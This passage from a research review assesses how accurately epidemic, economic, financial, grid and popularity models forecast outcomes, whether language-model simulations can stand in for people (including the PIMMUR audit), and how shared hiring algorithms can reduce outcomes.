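Deaths are also relatively easy to forecast, because most people who will die in the next two weeks have already caught the disease, and many already appear in the case counts. Case forecasters have no such advance notice. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only seven of 22 teams beat the no-change baseline for cases at state level. As cases climbed in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes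 fell within the 95 percent intervals. In December 2021, with Omicron spreading, the ensemble's intervals missed the reported number in most places at every horizon, and the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts.

Newer evaluations show a similar pattern. The ensemble in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) had 41 percent less error than a naive forecast for COVID-19 hospital admissions but only 12 percent less for influenza, and a curve-fitting model did worse than the naive forecast. The 28-day forecasts in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) were slow to pick up the rise in COVID-19 at the start of the season. A new influenza model in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (2026) captured the rapid growth in California's hospital admissions in late December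 2024. However, it missed the start of the epidemic in some other states, and its intervals were generally too narrow.

Forecasters can improve when somebody scores them every week. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a model entered in the CDC's influenza challenge for three winters. In 2023–24 it ranked 24th of 27 on the main score. Its developers refined the algorithm and its training data, and the following winter the model was among the best, though one good season could be luck. Without the public ranking, the developers would hardly have known how badly the earlier version was doing.

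### Testing conditional scenarios

Unlike the Forecast Hub, which predicted what would happen, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected what would happen under specific assumptions, such as that few people got vaccinated and a more contagious variant became dominant. Its record is relevant to the complaint that nobody can check a conditional scenario. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) checked how long the assumptions in 14 public rounds of projections stayed close to reality, then how accurate the projections were during that time.

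Nearly every round combined two values of one uncertain quantity with two values of another, which made four scenarios. The organisers hoped the actual value of each quantity would lie between the two they had chosen. If they assumed that either 70 or 80 percent of people would get vaccinated, for example, an actual figure of 75 percent counted as a success. They succeeded for 14 of the 19 quantities they could check. But in seven of the 14 rounds, a virus variant that no scenario had included invalidated the assumptions, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

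For the second step, Howerton and colleagues kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened, and only the weeks before an unforeseen variant took over. In those weeks, the combined projections had 39 percent less error than a no-change baseline for hospital admissions and 58 percent less for deaths. Compared with the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, they had about 41 percent more error for admissions and twice as much for deaths. Choosing the scenarios with hindsight helped the projections in both comparisons, but the four-week forecasts could use newer data.

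The projections were worse at predicting the epidemic's direction. They correctly classified the trend as rising, flat or falling 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, and they predicted only 24 percent of the rises.

Accurate assumptions did not guarantee an accurate projection. In two rounds in 2021, the scenarios covered the right range for how contagious the Delta variant was, but the projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than the modellers had expected, and people probably changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, partly because the modellers already had data on Omicron from South Africa.

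Two rounds of scenarios still informed the September 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. For that decision, officials needed to know how outcomes would differ with and without the boosters. Howerton and colleagues point out that their evaluation did not test such differences, which would be hard to do because only one of the two futures happens. Their work answers part of the complaint about scenarios by showing that researchers can check the assumptions and projections afterwards. But the comparison between policies, which is often the reason for building the scenarios, remains largely untested.

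### Economies

On 22 May 2020, two months into the UK's first lockdown, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020) forecast that UK GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, put the fall at 22.1 percent in August and revised it to 21.8 percent in September (ONS, 2020). Nothing comparable had happened since quarterly records began in 1955, so the forecasters could not simply have extended a trend.

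Their model divides the economy into 55 industries that buy from one another. The researchers estimated how many workers in each industry were non-essential and unable to work from home, and what customers would stop buying. They also had to choose how a firm's output changes when a supplier closes. One standard approach cuts output in proportion to the loss of any input, which would mean that closing restaurants cripples steelmaking, because steel companies buy restaurant meals. The researchers instead commissioned a survey asking industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without for two months, and let production continue without the others. The results were very sensitive to how the model handled missing inputs, so a map of who buys from whom would not have been enough.

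This is one of the best forecasts anyone has made with a network model, but it is only one forecast. It fell within the range that economic institutions and consulting firms were giving at the time, so it was not clearly more accurate than theirs. More than half the quarter had already passed when the forecast was made, and the researchers put the lockdown, by far the largest cause of the fall, into the model themselves. They were also unsure how to treat inputs of middling importance, and chose partly by seeing which option fitted the early data better.

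A year later, the same researchers published an evaluation of the forecast, *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021). They judged that the model had predicted total output very well and individual industries "to a large extent". Output multipliers, a popular shortcut for estimating how far a shock will spread, were only mildly useful. The original study also concluded that reopening just a few industries could lower total output, because their suppliers would still be closed. An accurate forecast of the lockdown's overall effect does little to confirm that conclusion, which concerns a conditional scenario.

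Agent-based models have stronger competitors in normal times. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated Austria with one artificial person for each of its more than 8 million people, plus firms, banks and a government. They started the simulation from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and ran it up to three years ahead. They compared its forecasts with those of other models, including an AR(1) model, which predicts a quarter's growth only from the previous quarter's growth.

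For GDP, the agent-based model's error was 1.7 percent smaller than the AR(1) model's at one quarter ahead and 2.7 percent larger at three years. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a model of the type that central banks commonly use did about as well as both. The agent-based model's error for GDP at three years was 49 percent smaller than that of a different statistical baseline, which forecast eight economic series together. That comparison is misleading on its own, because the plain AR(1) model also improved on that baseline. The 49 percent difference was not statistically significant either. Ten years contain only about three separate three-year periods, so a large difference can easily be luck.

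In another test, the researchers gave the models the actual future values of exports, imports and government spending. This halved the simple statistical model's three-year error for GDP. The agent-based model, which simulates every Austrian, was then 12 percent better, a much smaller gain and again not a significant difference.

Poledna and colleagues used revised data that forecasters would not have had at the time. Austria's tables of trade between industries, for example, usually appear four or five years late. Still, earlier agent-based models of whole economies had mostly reproduced general patterns such as booms and busts, and their forecasts were not competitive. Matching the AR(1) model was progress, particularly as their agent-based model can also forecast separate industries.

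*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) reported better results after adding housing, more detailed households and a more flexible way of setting production targets to the earlier agent-based model, and fitting it to all 38 OECD countries. In 33 of them, the extended model's three-year forecasts had less error than those of both the AR(1) model and the earlier agent-based model for every quantity tested, including GDP and inflation. Luck is a much less likely explanation with so many countries. But the researchers made these comparisons after the events, and an AR(1) model is a weak benchmark for a three-year forecast.

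Wiese and colleagues cite a review by Robert Axtell and Doyne Farmer to support the view that agent-based models are now a credible alternative to mainstream macroeconomics. Farmer also co-wrote the UK forecast and the 38-country test, so one circle of researchers produced much of the favourable evidence. Forecasts that outsiders scored in real time, as the Forecast Hub did for epidemics, would be more persuasive.

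### Banks and power grids

Before 2008, researchers in several countries, including Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and the UK, simulated what would happen if a bank failed to repay its loans from other banks. Christian Upper reviewed this work in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (2011). The simulations generally suggested that a chain of defaults was unlikely but could bring down a substantial part of a banking system if it occurred. Caccioli reports that later studies also typically find little contagion when they fit the models to real loan networks.

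The banking system then came close to collapse. The simulations had tracked losses spreading through loans but mostly left out forced sales of shared assets. Empirical studies that Caccioli reviews suggest that these sales do more damage than losses through loans and also make those losses worse. Later studies found that even stress tests that include both loans and forced sales underestimate the danger if they cover banks but leave out the investment funds and insurers that hold the same assets.

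The early simulations estimated which banks would fail if one bank defaulted and nothing else happened. Those estimates may well have been right, so it would be too harsh to call them failed forecasts. Governments rescued many of the banks whose defaults would have tested them. The mistake was to treat a low estimate of contagion through one channel as evidence that the whole system was safe. More conventional economics did no better. Jean-Claude Trichet, who ran the European Central Bank during the crisis, said that policymakers had "felt abandoned by conventional tools".

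Engineers have a much better map of the power grid than regulators had of the banks, but a map of connections can still mislead. Suppose two lines bring 60 and 40 megawatts to a city, and each can carry 70. If either line fails, all 100 megawatts shift to the other, which overloads and shuts down. The city would look safe on a diagram of nodes and links, because one line still connects it after the first failure.

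Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* They simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and measured the damage in two ways. One used only the pattern of connections, for example how much longer paths became. The other estimated the size of the blackout with a model of how power flows and overloads spread. Both showed that targeted attacks do more harm than random failures. For individual failures, though, the two measures were only mildly correlated, and they differed on which kinds of attack were worst. The researchers concluded that measures based only on connections can be misleading. They judged those measures against a simulation, not a record of blackouts, but the simulation included the physics that the simpler measures ignored.

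### Online popularity

An experiment on music suggests that some outcomes would remain unpredictable even with the better data that forecasters in epidemics and banking might hope for. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, invited more than 14,000 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

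All eight worlds started with the same songs and zero downloads, yet different songs became hits in each. Small early advantages, partly due to chance, grew as later visitors followed earlier ones. Seeing other people's choices made the popular songs more popular, but it also made it harder to predict which songs would become popular. Quality, measured by the choices of people who saw no download counts, still had some effect. The best songs rarely did badly, the worst rarely did well, and most of the others could end up almost anywhere. The researchers had designed the market and recorded every download, so missing data cannot explain the differences between worlds.

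The spread of social media posts seems hard to predict for similar reasons. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how far Twitter posts would spread, using extensive data on users, content and past performance. Their best model explained less than half of the variation. In simulations, even slight uncertainty about how appealing each post was considerably reduced the best achievable accuracy.

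Predictions improve once a post has begun to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) used the first few reshares of photos on Facebook to predict whether each photo would reach twice as many reshares. They were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Besides having this early data, they had an easier task, since they only had to predict whether the number would double.

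### Early-warning signals

Some researchers hope to detect that a system is close to a sudden change without modeling it in detail. They expect a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a fraction f of any deviation from normal remains a week later, and random shocks of the same typical size arrive every week. The variance is then proportional to 1/(1 − f²). If f rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, and each week's value correlates more strongly with the previous week's. An observer could in principle see both changes before the system tips.

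The best-known success is an experiment on a US lake, described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011). The researchers gradually added predatory fish over three years until the lake's food web changed. By comparing the lake with an undisturbed one next to it, they found warning signs more than a year before the change was complete. They were pushing the lake slowly towards a change they expected, which is the situation the theory describes.

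The signals have done much worse on records of lakes that nobody was manipulating. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested a range of indicators on plankton data from several countries. Most did no better than chance. Few of the abrupt changes in the data were tipping points of the kind the theory requires, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers processed the data.

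Many reported successes come from past cases that researchers chose because a collapse had occurred. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows why this is a problem, using simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but occasionally collapsed by chance. In the runs that ended in collapse, the data often showed the supposed warning signs, because a chance drift toward collapse looks much like slow recovery. To find out how often a signal gives a false alarm, researchers also need records of systems that showed the signal and did not collapse.

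Even a reliable signal of this type would miss sudden shocks from outside, such as a new virus variant arriving from abroad, because they can occur without any gradual loss of stability to detect beforehand.

### What the successes have in common

The table lists the main results. The rows on banks, grids and lakes cover diagnoses of weakness, which researchers cannot score the way they score dated forecasts.

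| What researchers predicted | Horizon | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 deaths (Cramer and colleagues) | 1–4 weeks | No change | Ensemble had 39 percent less error |
| US COVID-19 cases by state (Lopez and colleagues) | 1–4 weeks | No change | 7 of 22 teams did better |
| US COVID-19 deaths under scenarios (Howerton and colleagues) | Up to a year, scored only while assumptions held | No change | 58 percent less error |
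| UK output, second quarter of 2020 (Pichler and colleagues) | Under six weeks to the end of the quarter | Other forecasters | 0.6 points from the first official figure, within the others' range |
| Austrian GDP (Poledna and colleagues) | 3 months to 3 years | AR(1) model | No significant difference |
| GDP, inflation and other series in 38 countries (Wiese and colleagues) | 3 years | AR(1) and earlier agent-based model | Less error in 33 countries |
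| Losses through loans between banks (Upper) | None stated | None | Mostly small, with shared assets largely left out |
| Damage from grid failures (Hines and colleagues) | None stated | Power-flow simulation | Only mild correlation |
| Spread of Twitter posts (Martin and colleagues) | From the time of posting | Average spread | Less than half of the variation explained |
| Abrupt change in lakes (O'Brien and colleagues) | Varied | Chance | Most indicators no better |

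In the clearest successes, forecasters had good measurements of the connections or flows that mattered, understood how effects pass along them, looked only weeks ahead and soon found out whether they were right. The failures, however, show that these conditions are less decisive than they seem.

Measuring a network's connections does not guarantee an accurate forecast and is not always necessary for one. The grid researchers knew where every line ran, but the measures based on that map alone still misjudged the damage. Some of the best models in the Forecast Hub did little more than extend recent patterns in the data. A map of connections matters most for questions about particular parts, such as which factories must stop when a supplier closes, and less for forecasting next week's national total.

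Understanding the mechanism can also lead researchers to conclude that nobody can forecast the outcome. The researchers who ran the music experiment understood their market about as well as anyone could. They could explain why hits emerged and predict that the most popular songs would take a larger share when people saw one another's choices, but they could not predict which of the middling songs would become hits.

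Short horizons and frequent feedback help a great deal, but forecasters of COVID-19 cases had both and still failed during surges. Forecasters of deaths did better because deaths followed from infections already in the data. Most of the other successful forecasts also concerned changes that had already started. The UK lockdown was two months old when Pichler and colleagues published their forecast, South Africa had already been through the start of its Omicron wave, and the Facebook photos had begun to spread. The models were good at predicting the later consequences of such changes but much worse at predicting the changes themselves, such as the start of an influenza season, a new variant or a hit song.

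Feedback is also scarce for rare events. Influenza forecasters get a new result every week, but a modeller of banking crises may wait decades for one. A model of rare disasters can therefore look sound for years simply because it has not been tested, as the interbank simulations that predicted small losses did before 2008.

Claims about AI vary widely in how closely they resemble the successful cases. Predicting which services will stop within hours of a large AI provider going offline is relatively tractable if engineers know which services depend on it. Forecasting how varied public opinion will be after ten years of widespread AI use is closer to a 20-week epidemic projection, but without the weekly counts that let epidemiologists discover their mistakes.

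## Can language models stand in for people in simulations?

Most of the forecasts in the last section came from equations and written rules, and written rules describe people crudely. Even in the classroom test of Schelling's model, where students only had to choose a square on a grid, the researchers had to correct the rule after watching them play. It would be much harder to write a rule for how someone reacts to a false story about vaccines, or to an evacuation order from an official they distrust.

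LLM-based simulation seems to avoid this problem, because a large language model has learned from vast amounts of text in which people argue, gossip and change their minds. A traditional opinion model gives each person a number, say between −1 and 1. In an LLM-based simulation, the modeller describes the person in a sentence such as "You strongly believe in X" and asks the language model what that person would do next. Some researchers already ask simulated people about policy. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

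### One run, step by step

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, ran an imitation of Twitter with 500 simulated users. Each user has a persona, a written description based on one real person's answers to a large survey of American voters in 2020. One persona is a married 32-year-old data analyst in California who voted for Joe Biden, considers herself slightly liberal and likes wine tasting. She also "loves" scientists and "hates" Donald Trump. Survey respondents rated groups and politicians from 0 to 100, and the researchers described ratings of 90 or more as "loves" and ratings of 10 or less as "hates". The language model writes the persona's public biography, which can be up to 140 characters long.

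When her turn comes, the program sends the language model her persona and a feed of ten posts. In one version, five posts come from accounts she follows and an algorithm picks the other five, favouring the opposing party. The model then has her repost something, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If she reposts, the program gives the model the biography and follower count of the post's author, and the model chooses whether she follows that author. Her choices change what she and others see later. After 5,000 such steps, the researchers measure the network, for example by counting how many links cross party lines.

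Many simulations also include a memory. Simple ones copy recent events into the next prompt, and more elaborate ones have the language model condense those events into lasting beliefs. *Generative Agents* (2023), an early example, gave the inhabitants of a virtual town memories and plans, and asked 100 people to compare the characters' interview answers. The aim was believable behaviour, but a character can be believable without doing what any real person would do. Later researchers therefore began comparing simulated people with the people they were meant to represent.

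### Predicting individual answers

The best-known comparison is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The result usually quoted from the first version is that the simulations predicted participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced them when they retook the survey two weeks later. The share of answers the simulations got right was lower than 85 percent, because participants didn't always repeat their own answers.

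The latest version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, participants repeated 79.5 percent of their own answers. Simulations based on the interviews matched 69.4 percent of participants' answers, and 72.8 percent when they also had the person's answers to other survey questions. Simulations given only demographic facts such as age, race and party matched 60.4 percent. Giving everyone the most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent, which is about 75 percent of the participants' own consistency. The interviews clearly helped, but the figure of 85 percent is less impressive when a method that uses no knowledge of the individual reaches 75 percent.

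A conventional statistical model scored 72.6 percent, as well as the best of these simulations, but it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same questions. The language model can be used on questions that nobody has asked yet because it doesn't need those answers. It was worse at predicting behaviour. In economic games with real money, even the simulations with the most information predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players were too inclined to maximise their earnings.

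*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as people who had seen one message or another, and took the difference between the groups' answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

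The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, addresses the worry that GPT-4's training data already included reports of the experiments. The correlation remained high for studies that had not appeared when that data ended. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, which tested 606 effects, correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects, which a high correlation can hide. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the simulation predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is five times too high. Such a simulation could help a campaign choose the best message, but would greatly overestimate how many votes the message would win.

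Later studies have mostly found the same mixture of success and distortion. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics, but did worse on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, cite a replication by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced effects from psychology and management experiments but consistently overstated their size. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, even the best-informed simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

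The advantage over simpler methods can also be small. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a language model on survey questions that were not used in its training. On average, about 4.5 percent of the simulated respondents would have had to change their answer to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1 percent for a statistical model that used only demographics.

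### Why good individual predictions are not enough

In all these tests, each simulated person answered alone. A simulation of a society must also capture how people react to one another, and small errors about individuals can then matter a lot. Language models tend to make people too similar. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulated answers varied only 70 percent as much as real ones when the personas contained just demographics, and 87 percent as much when they contained interviews and surveys.

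The crowd of 100 from the first section, whose thresholds of 0 to 99 led everyone to riot, shows what effect this could have. Suppose a simulation gets the average threshold right and ranks all 100 people correctly, but shrinks the differences between them to 87 percent of their true size. Each person's threshold is then off by only about three on average. But the lowest threshold is now above 6, so nobody starts and the simulation predicts no riot. These predictions would be very accurate by the standards of survey research, but they would badly mislead the police.

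Errors about individuals don't always matter much. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, cite a simulation where language models with simple and fairly uniform behaviour still produced segregation like that in Schelling's model. They argue that variety of behaviour across the population is often more important than how human each member seems. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, fewer than half explicitly checked this variety, and most of those that did found less variety than among people.

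Simulations of online debate also depend on how people change their minds after reading what others have written, which surveys don't test. Pohl and colleagues asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, then showed them three Reddit comments on each and asked again. Six language models simulated each participant's second answer. When the models were given the participant's starting view, five of the six showed no systematic lean, although their average errors ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. All six failed when they had to infer the starting view from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic.

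The simulated people also made small changes of opinion more often than the participants, who often kept their original opinion but sometimes moved a long way. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were barely correlated with the participants' rankings. One model's responses, those of Gemini 3 Flash, also depended on wording that made little difference to people. Its simulated participants lowered their support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when the question was phrased in favour of it, but by only 0.05 when it was phrased against. The actual participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36.

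Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift". Even if a simulation starts from people's real opinions, the second round starts from opinions the language model produced, and the models did poorly when they started from their own guesses. The study covered only one round, so it doesn't show how fast errors would build up. But many debate simulations run for several rounds and start from random opinions rather than realistic ones.

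### The PIMMUR audit

Validation was already a weak point of agent-based modelling when a person wrote every rule. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg, who argue that language models may make simulated behaviour more realistic but also add new sources of uncertainty. Nobody can inspect a language model's reasons for a choice the way they could inspect a written rule. Results may also depend on the language model's cultural biases, how its developer trained it to behave, or the wording of a prompt. Larooij and Törnberg have worked with the method themselves. They built the Twitter-like platform described above, and Törnberg co-wrote the study that used it.

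The largest check of the field so far is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), which examined 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six principles that a study should follow if it makes claims about human societies. The percentages below exclude studies that didn't report enough to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
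|---|---|---|
| Profile | The simulated people differ in background, personality, values or role | 85 percent |
| Interaction | They respond to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 93 percent |
| Memory | They carry what has happened into later rounds | 84 percent |
| Minimal control | The instructions do not push them towards the expected result | 47 percent |
| Unawareness | The language model cannot tell which experiment it is in | 38 percent |
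| Realism | The researchers compare the outcome with data on people, not only with a theory | 36 percent |

Of the studies, 91.1 percent broke at least one principle, and only 14 met all six. Some violations may not affect the outcome, so 91.1 percent is not the share of results that are false. The minimal-control figure is also somewhat uncertain, because six language models judged whether the instructions were too leading, and they agreed only moderately with human judges. The models sometimes flagged personality descriptions that the human judges considered legitimate.

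To test for unawareness, the auditors gave six recent language models the instructions from each study and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 percent of cases. This is a problem because the training data include many classic experiments, so a model that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, may reproduce the textbook result instead of what the simulated person would do. In an earlier check of 39 papers, the recognition rate for older models was 50.8 percent. The two checks covered different papers, but the auditors conclude that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. If so, more capable models will not necessarily simulate people more accurately.

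A model can recognise an experiment when asked about it without that recognition having changed the result. For stronger evidence, the auditors redid five experiments to follow the principles more closely, and four of the results changed.

The first was about fake news. The original instructions included a sentence telling the simulated people to show confirmation bias, or favor information that fits what they already believe. When the auditors removed that sentence, the average share who came to believe the false story fell from 56 to 33 percent. The second tested the theory that groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. Stable patterns made up 61 percent of outcomes when the program showed everyone who liked whom, but 34 percent when they had to work it out from conversation. In the original version, the language model often cited the theory by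 name in its reasoning.

In a game of telephone among fifteen simulated people, the message lost its meaning significantly faster when they were not told to pass it on "as accurately as possible". In a test of herd behaviour, simulated people were less likely to switch to the majority's answer when they had to learn of it through discussion than when the prompt stated how many others had chosen it. The fifth result held up, because simulated people who chose friends after talking to them formed a network with a few very popular members, much as they had when they could see how many friends everyone had.

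These reruns used old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and some changed several things at once. The auditors mainly compared the new designs with the old ones rather than with groups of people, so they showed that the original findings depended on the design, but not that the new findings are closer to human behaviour. For example, in the fake-news experiment, simulated people who weren't instructed to be biased often asked for independent verification and used the language model's own knowledge to reject false claims. For scientific falsehoods, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, nearly every run had no believers left within five rounds, which is hardly realistic for the public. Researchers who want to study gullible people with a well-informed language model may have to tell it to be gullible, which makes gullibility an assumption, as it would be in a model with written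 rules.

### Small changes in a persona

Ye and colleagues had two simulated players play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player earned nothing. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted to earn as much as possible. The researchers changed only the layout of the description, which should have made no difference, presenting it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

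With GPT-5.2, players whose persona was written as a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than players whose persona was written as a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Two researchers using GPT-5.2 could therefore have published opposite findings about when people cooperate because one wrote personas as paragraphs and the other wrote them as lists.

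Changing how the players saw the history of the game, by contrast, had little effect. In a second simulation, of an online debate about AI regulation, the number of past events the simulated users remembered made no significant difference, while showing them ten posts instead of five slightly increased the share of interactions between users who agreed. Nobody could have known beforehand which choices would matter, or for which model. DeepSeek's stability also doesn't make it a better simulator of people, since it may be wrong in the same way every time.

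Michailidis and colleagues varied a less trivial choice, which survey answers to include in the personas. With full personas, their simulated Twitter split into two camps with almost no links between them. They then removed the lists of loves and hates, the statement of party identity and finally the 2020 vote, leaving each person's ideology, main concerns and demographics. Links between the parties became much more common and approached the 21.5 percent that another study had found among American state legislators on Twitter. The largest change came when both the love-and-hate lists and party identity were gone. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies made little difference, so most of the division came from the instructions inside the personas rather than from how users saw one another.

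Segregation in Schelling's model was surprising because nobody had built it in, whereas here the researchers had, in effect, built it in by telling simulated people whom they hated. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that this happens because a survey records people's opinions but often not how much they care about them. Someone who thinks about politics once a month gets a persona in which every political opinion is always active. Political division stayed the same even when the researchers added a nonpolitical passion by telling half the users that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it.

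No version of the persona matched every benchmark. Removing the lists of loves and hates brought feelings about the two parties into line with the survey, but left the network almost completely divided. Once links among simulated Democrats and Republicans looked realistic, their feelings about the parties were milder than those of the real respondents. The benchmarks are also imperfect, because legislators and people who follow politicians are not typical users. A modeller who picks a persona because it fits one benchmark, such as the structure of real networks, would still need to test it on data that were not used to choose it.

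### Practice runs and policy tests

Defenders of the method accept many of these problems but say critics judge it by the wrong standard. Wu and colleagues argue that social simulations are mainly for suggesting explanations and hypotheses, which researchers can then test on people. They are wary of claims to have "predicted" past events, because the model's training data may describe those events, and the model may still recognise them when names and dates are removed from the prompt. Their defence is close to Epstein's defence of agent-based models in general, and it is reasonable as long as somebody does test the hypotheses on people.

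Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* describes other modest uses, such as running pilot studies and estimating how many participants an experiment needs. Jacy Reese Anthis, a supporter of the method, concedes there that language models give less varied and sometimes flattering answers and don't generalise well to new settings. Even estimating the number of participants can go wrong, because the number needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A simulation that makes the effect 4.9 times too large would recommend about one twenty-fourth of the participants required. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies a safer arrangement, in which the model's predictions supplement data from human participants.

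The most practical example is in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025), which describes more than a year of work with a university's emergency team as it prepared for a graduation ceremony. The researchers built a simulation of 13,000 people who moved around, talked and reacted to announcements. The team knew about older crowd models but doubted that they captured enough of the local situation. The researchers therefore began with scenarios the team could check against reality, and used early, imperfect versions to draw out knowledge the staff had never written down. The simulation influenced volunteer training and evacuation procedures without anyone having to believe that it forecast an actual emergency. Like a fire drill, it could reveal problems in a plan, but it couldn't show that a new procedure would save more lives than the old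 one.

That kind of claim needs much stronger evidence. Ye and colleagues would require the least testing when researchers are exploring ideas, more when they are explaining why something happens, and the most when they are advising on policy. For policy, they would vary the personas, the memory, the rules of interaction and the language model, and check whether the conclusion holds. These checks are necessary, but a conclusion can pass all of them and still be wrong about people.

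A convincing test would compare the simulated effect of a policy with its measured effect on a group of people who influence one another. Suppose a social media company plans to switch some randomly chosen communities to a chronological feed. Before the trial begins, the modellers would use several language models and several ways of writing the personas to predict how much links between political opponents will increase. They would publish these predictions with two others for comparison, one from a simple rule-based model and one of no change. Because the trial would not have happened yet, its result could not be in the language models' training data. One success might be luck, so the modellers would have to predict the size of the effect, and not only its direction, in many trials, including some in which the policy fails.

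Hewitt and colleagues have come fairly close to this standard for people who answer survey questions on their own, except on the size of effects. Simulations of people who influence one another are much further from it. Of the studies in the PIMMUR audit that could be judged on realism, only about a third compared their results with data on real people.

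## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Simulated people tend to be too alike, partly because one language model generates all their answers. Real decisions could also become too alike if more employers, lenders or hospitals rely on the same algorithms, a pattern called algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies, and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies, already used the same service to screen résumés.

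A flaw in a shared system would affect all its users at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can also do harm even when the algorithm works as intended and is more accurate than what it replaced.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells the same ranking to both.

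A simplified version shows what can go wrong. Suppose a large pool contains two outstanding candidates, and each evaluation identifies at most one of them, with equal chances of it being either. A firm's own evaluators succeed 50 percent of the time, and the algorithm succeeds 85 percent of the time. A firm hires someone ordinary if it identifies nobody outstanding or if the candidate it identifies has already taken the other job.

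If the two firms go through 1,000 rounds of hiring, each using its own evaluator, whichever firm chooses first hires an outstanding person 500 times on average. The other firm also picks an outstanding person 500 times, but in 125 of those rounds its rival has just hired that person, so it hires one only 375 times. Together they make 875 outstanding hires, or about 438 each.

If only Alder buys the algorithm, its total rises to about 744 and Birch's falls to 394. Birch can then raise its total to 425 by buying the algorithm too. But both firms then have the same list, with at most one outstanding person on it, so whichever firm chooses second always hires someone ordinary. Alder's total also falls to 425. Together they make 850 outstanding hires, fewer than before the algorithm existed, and neither firm can do better by giving it up alone.

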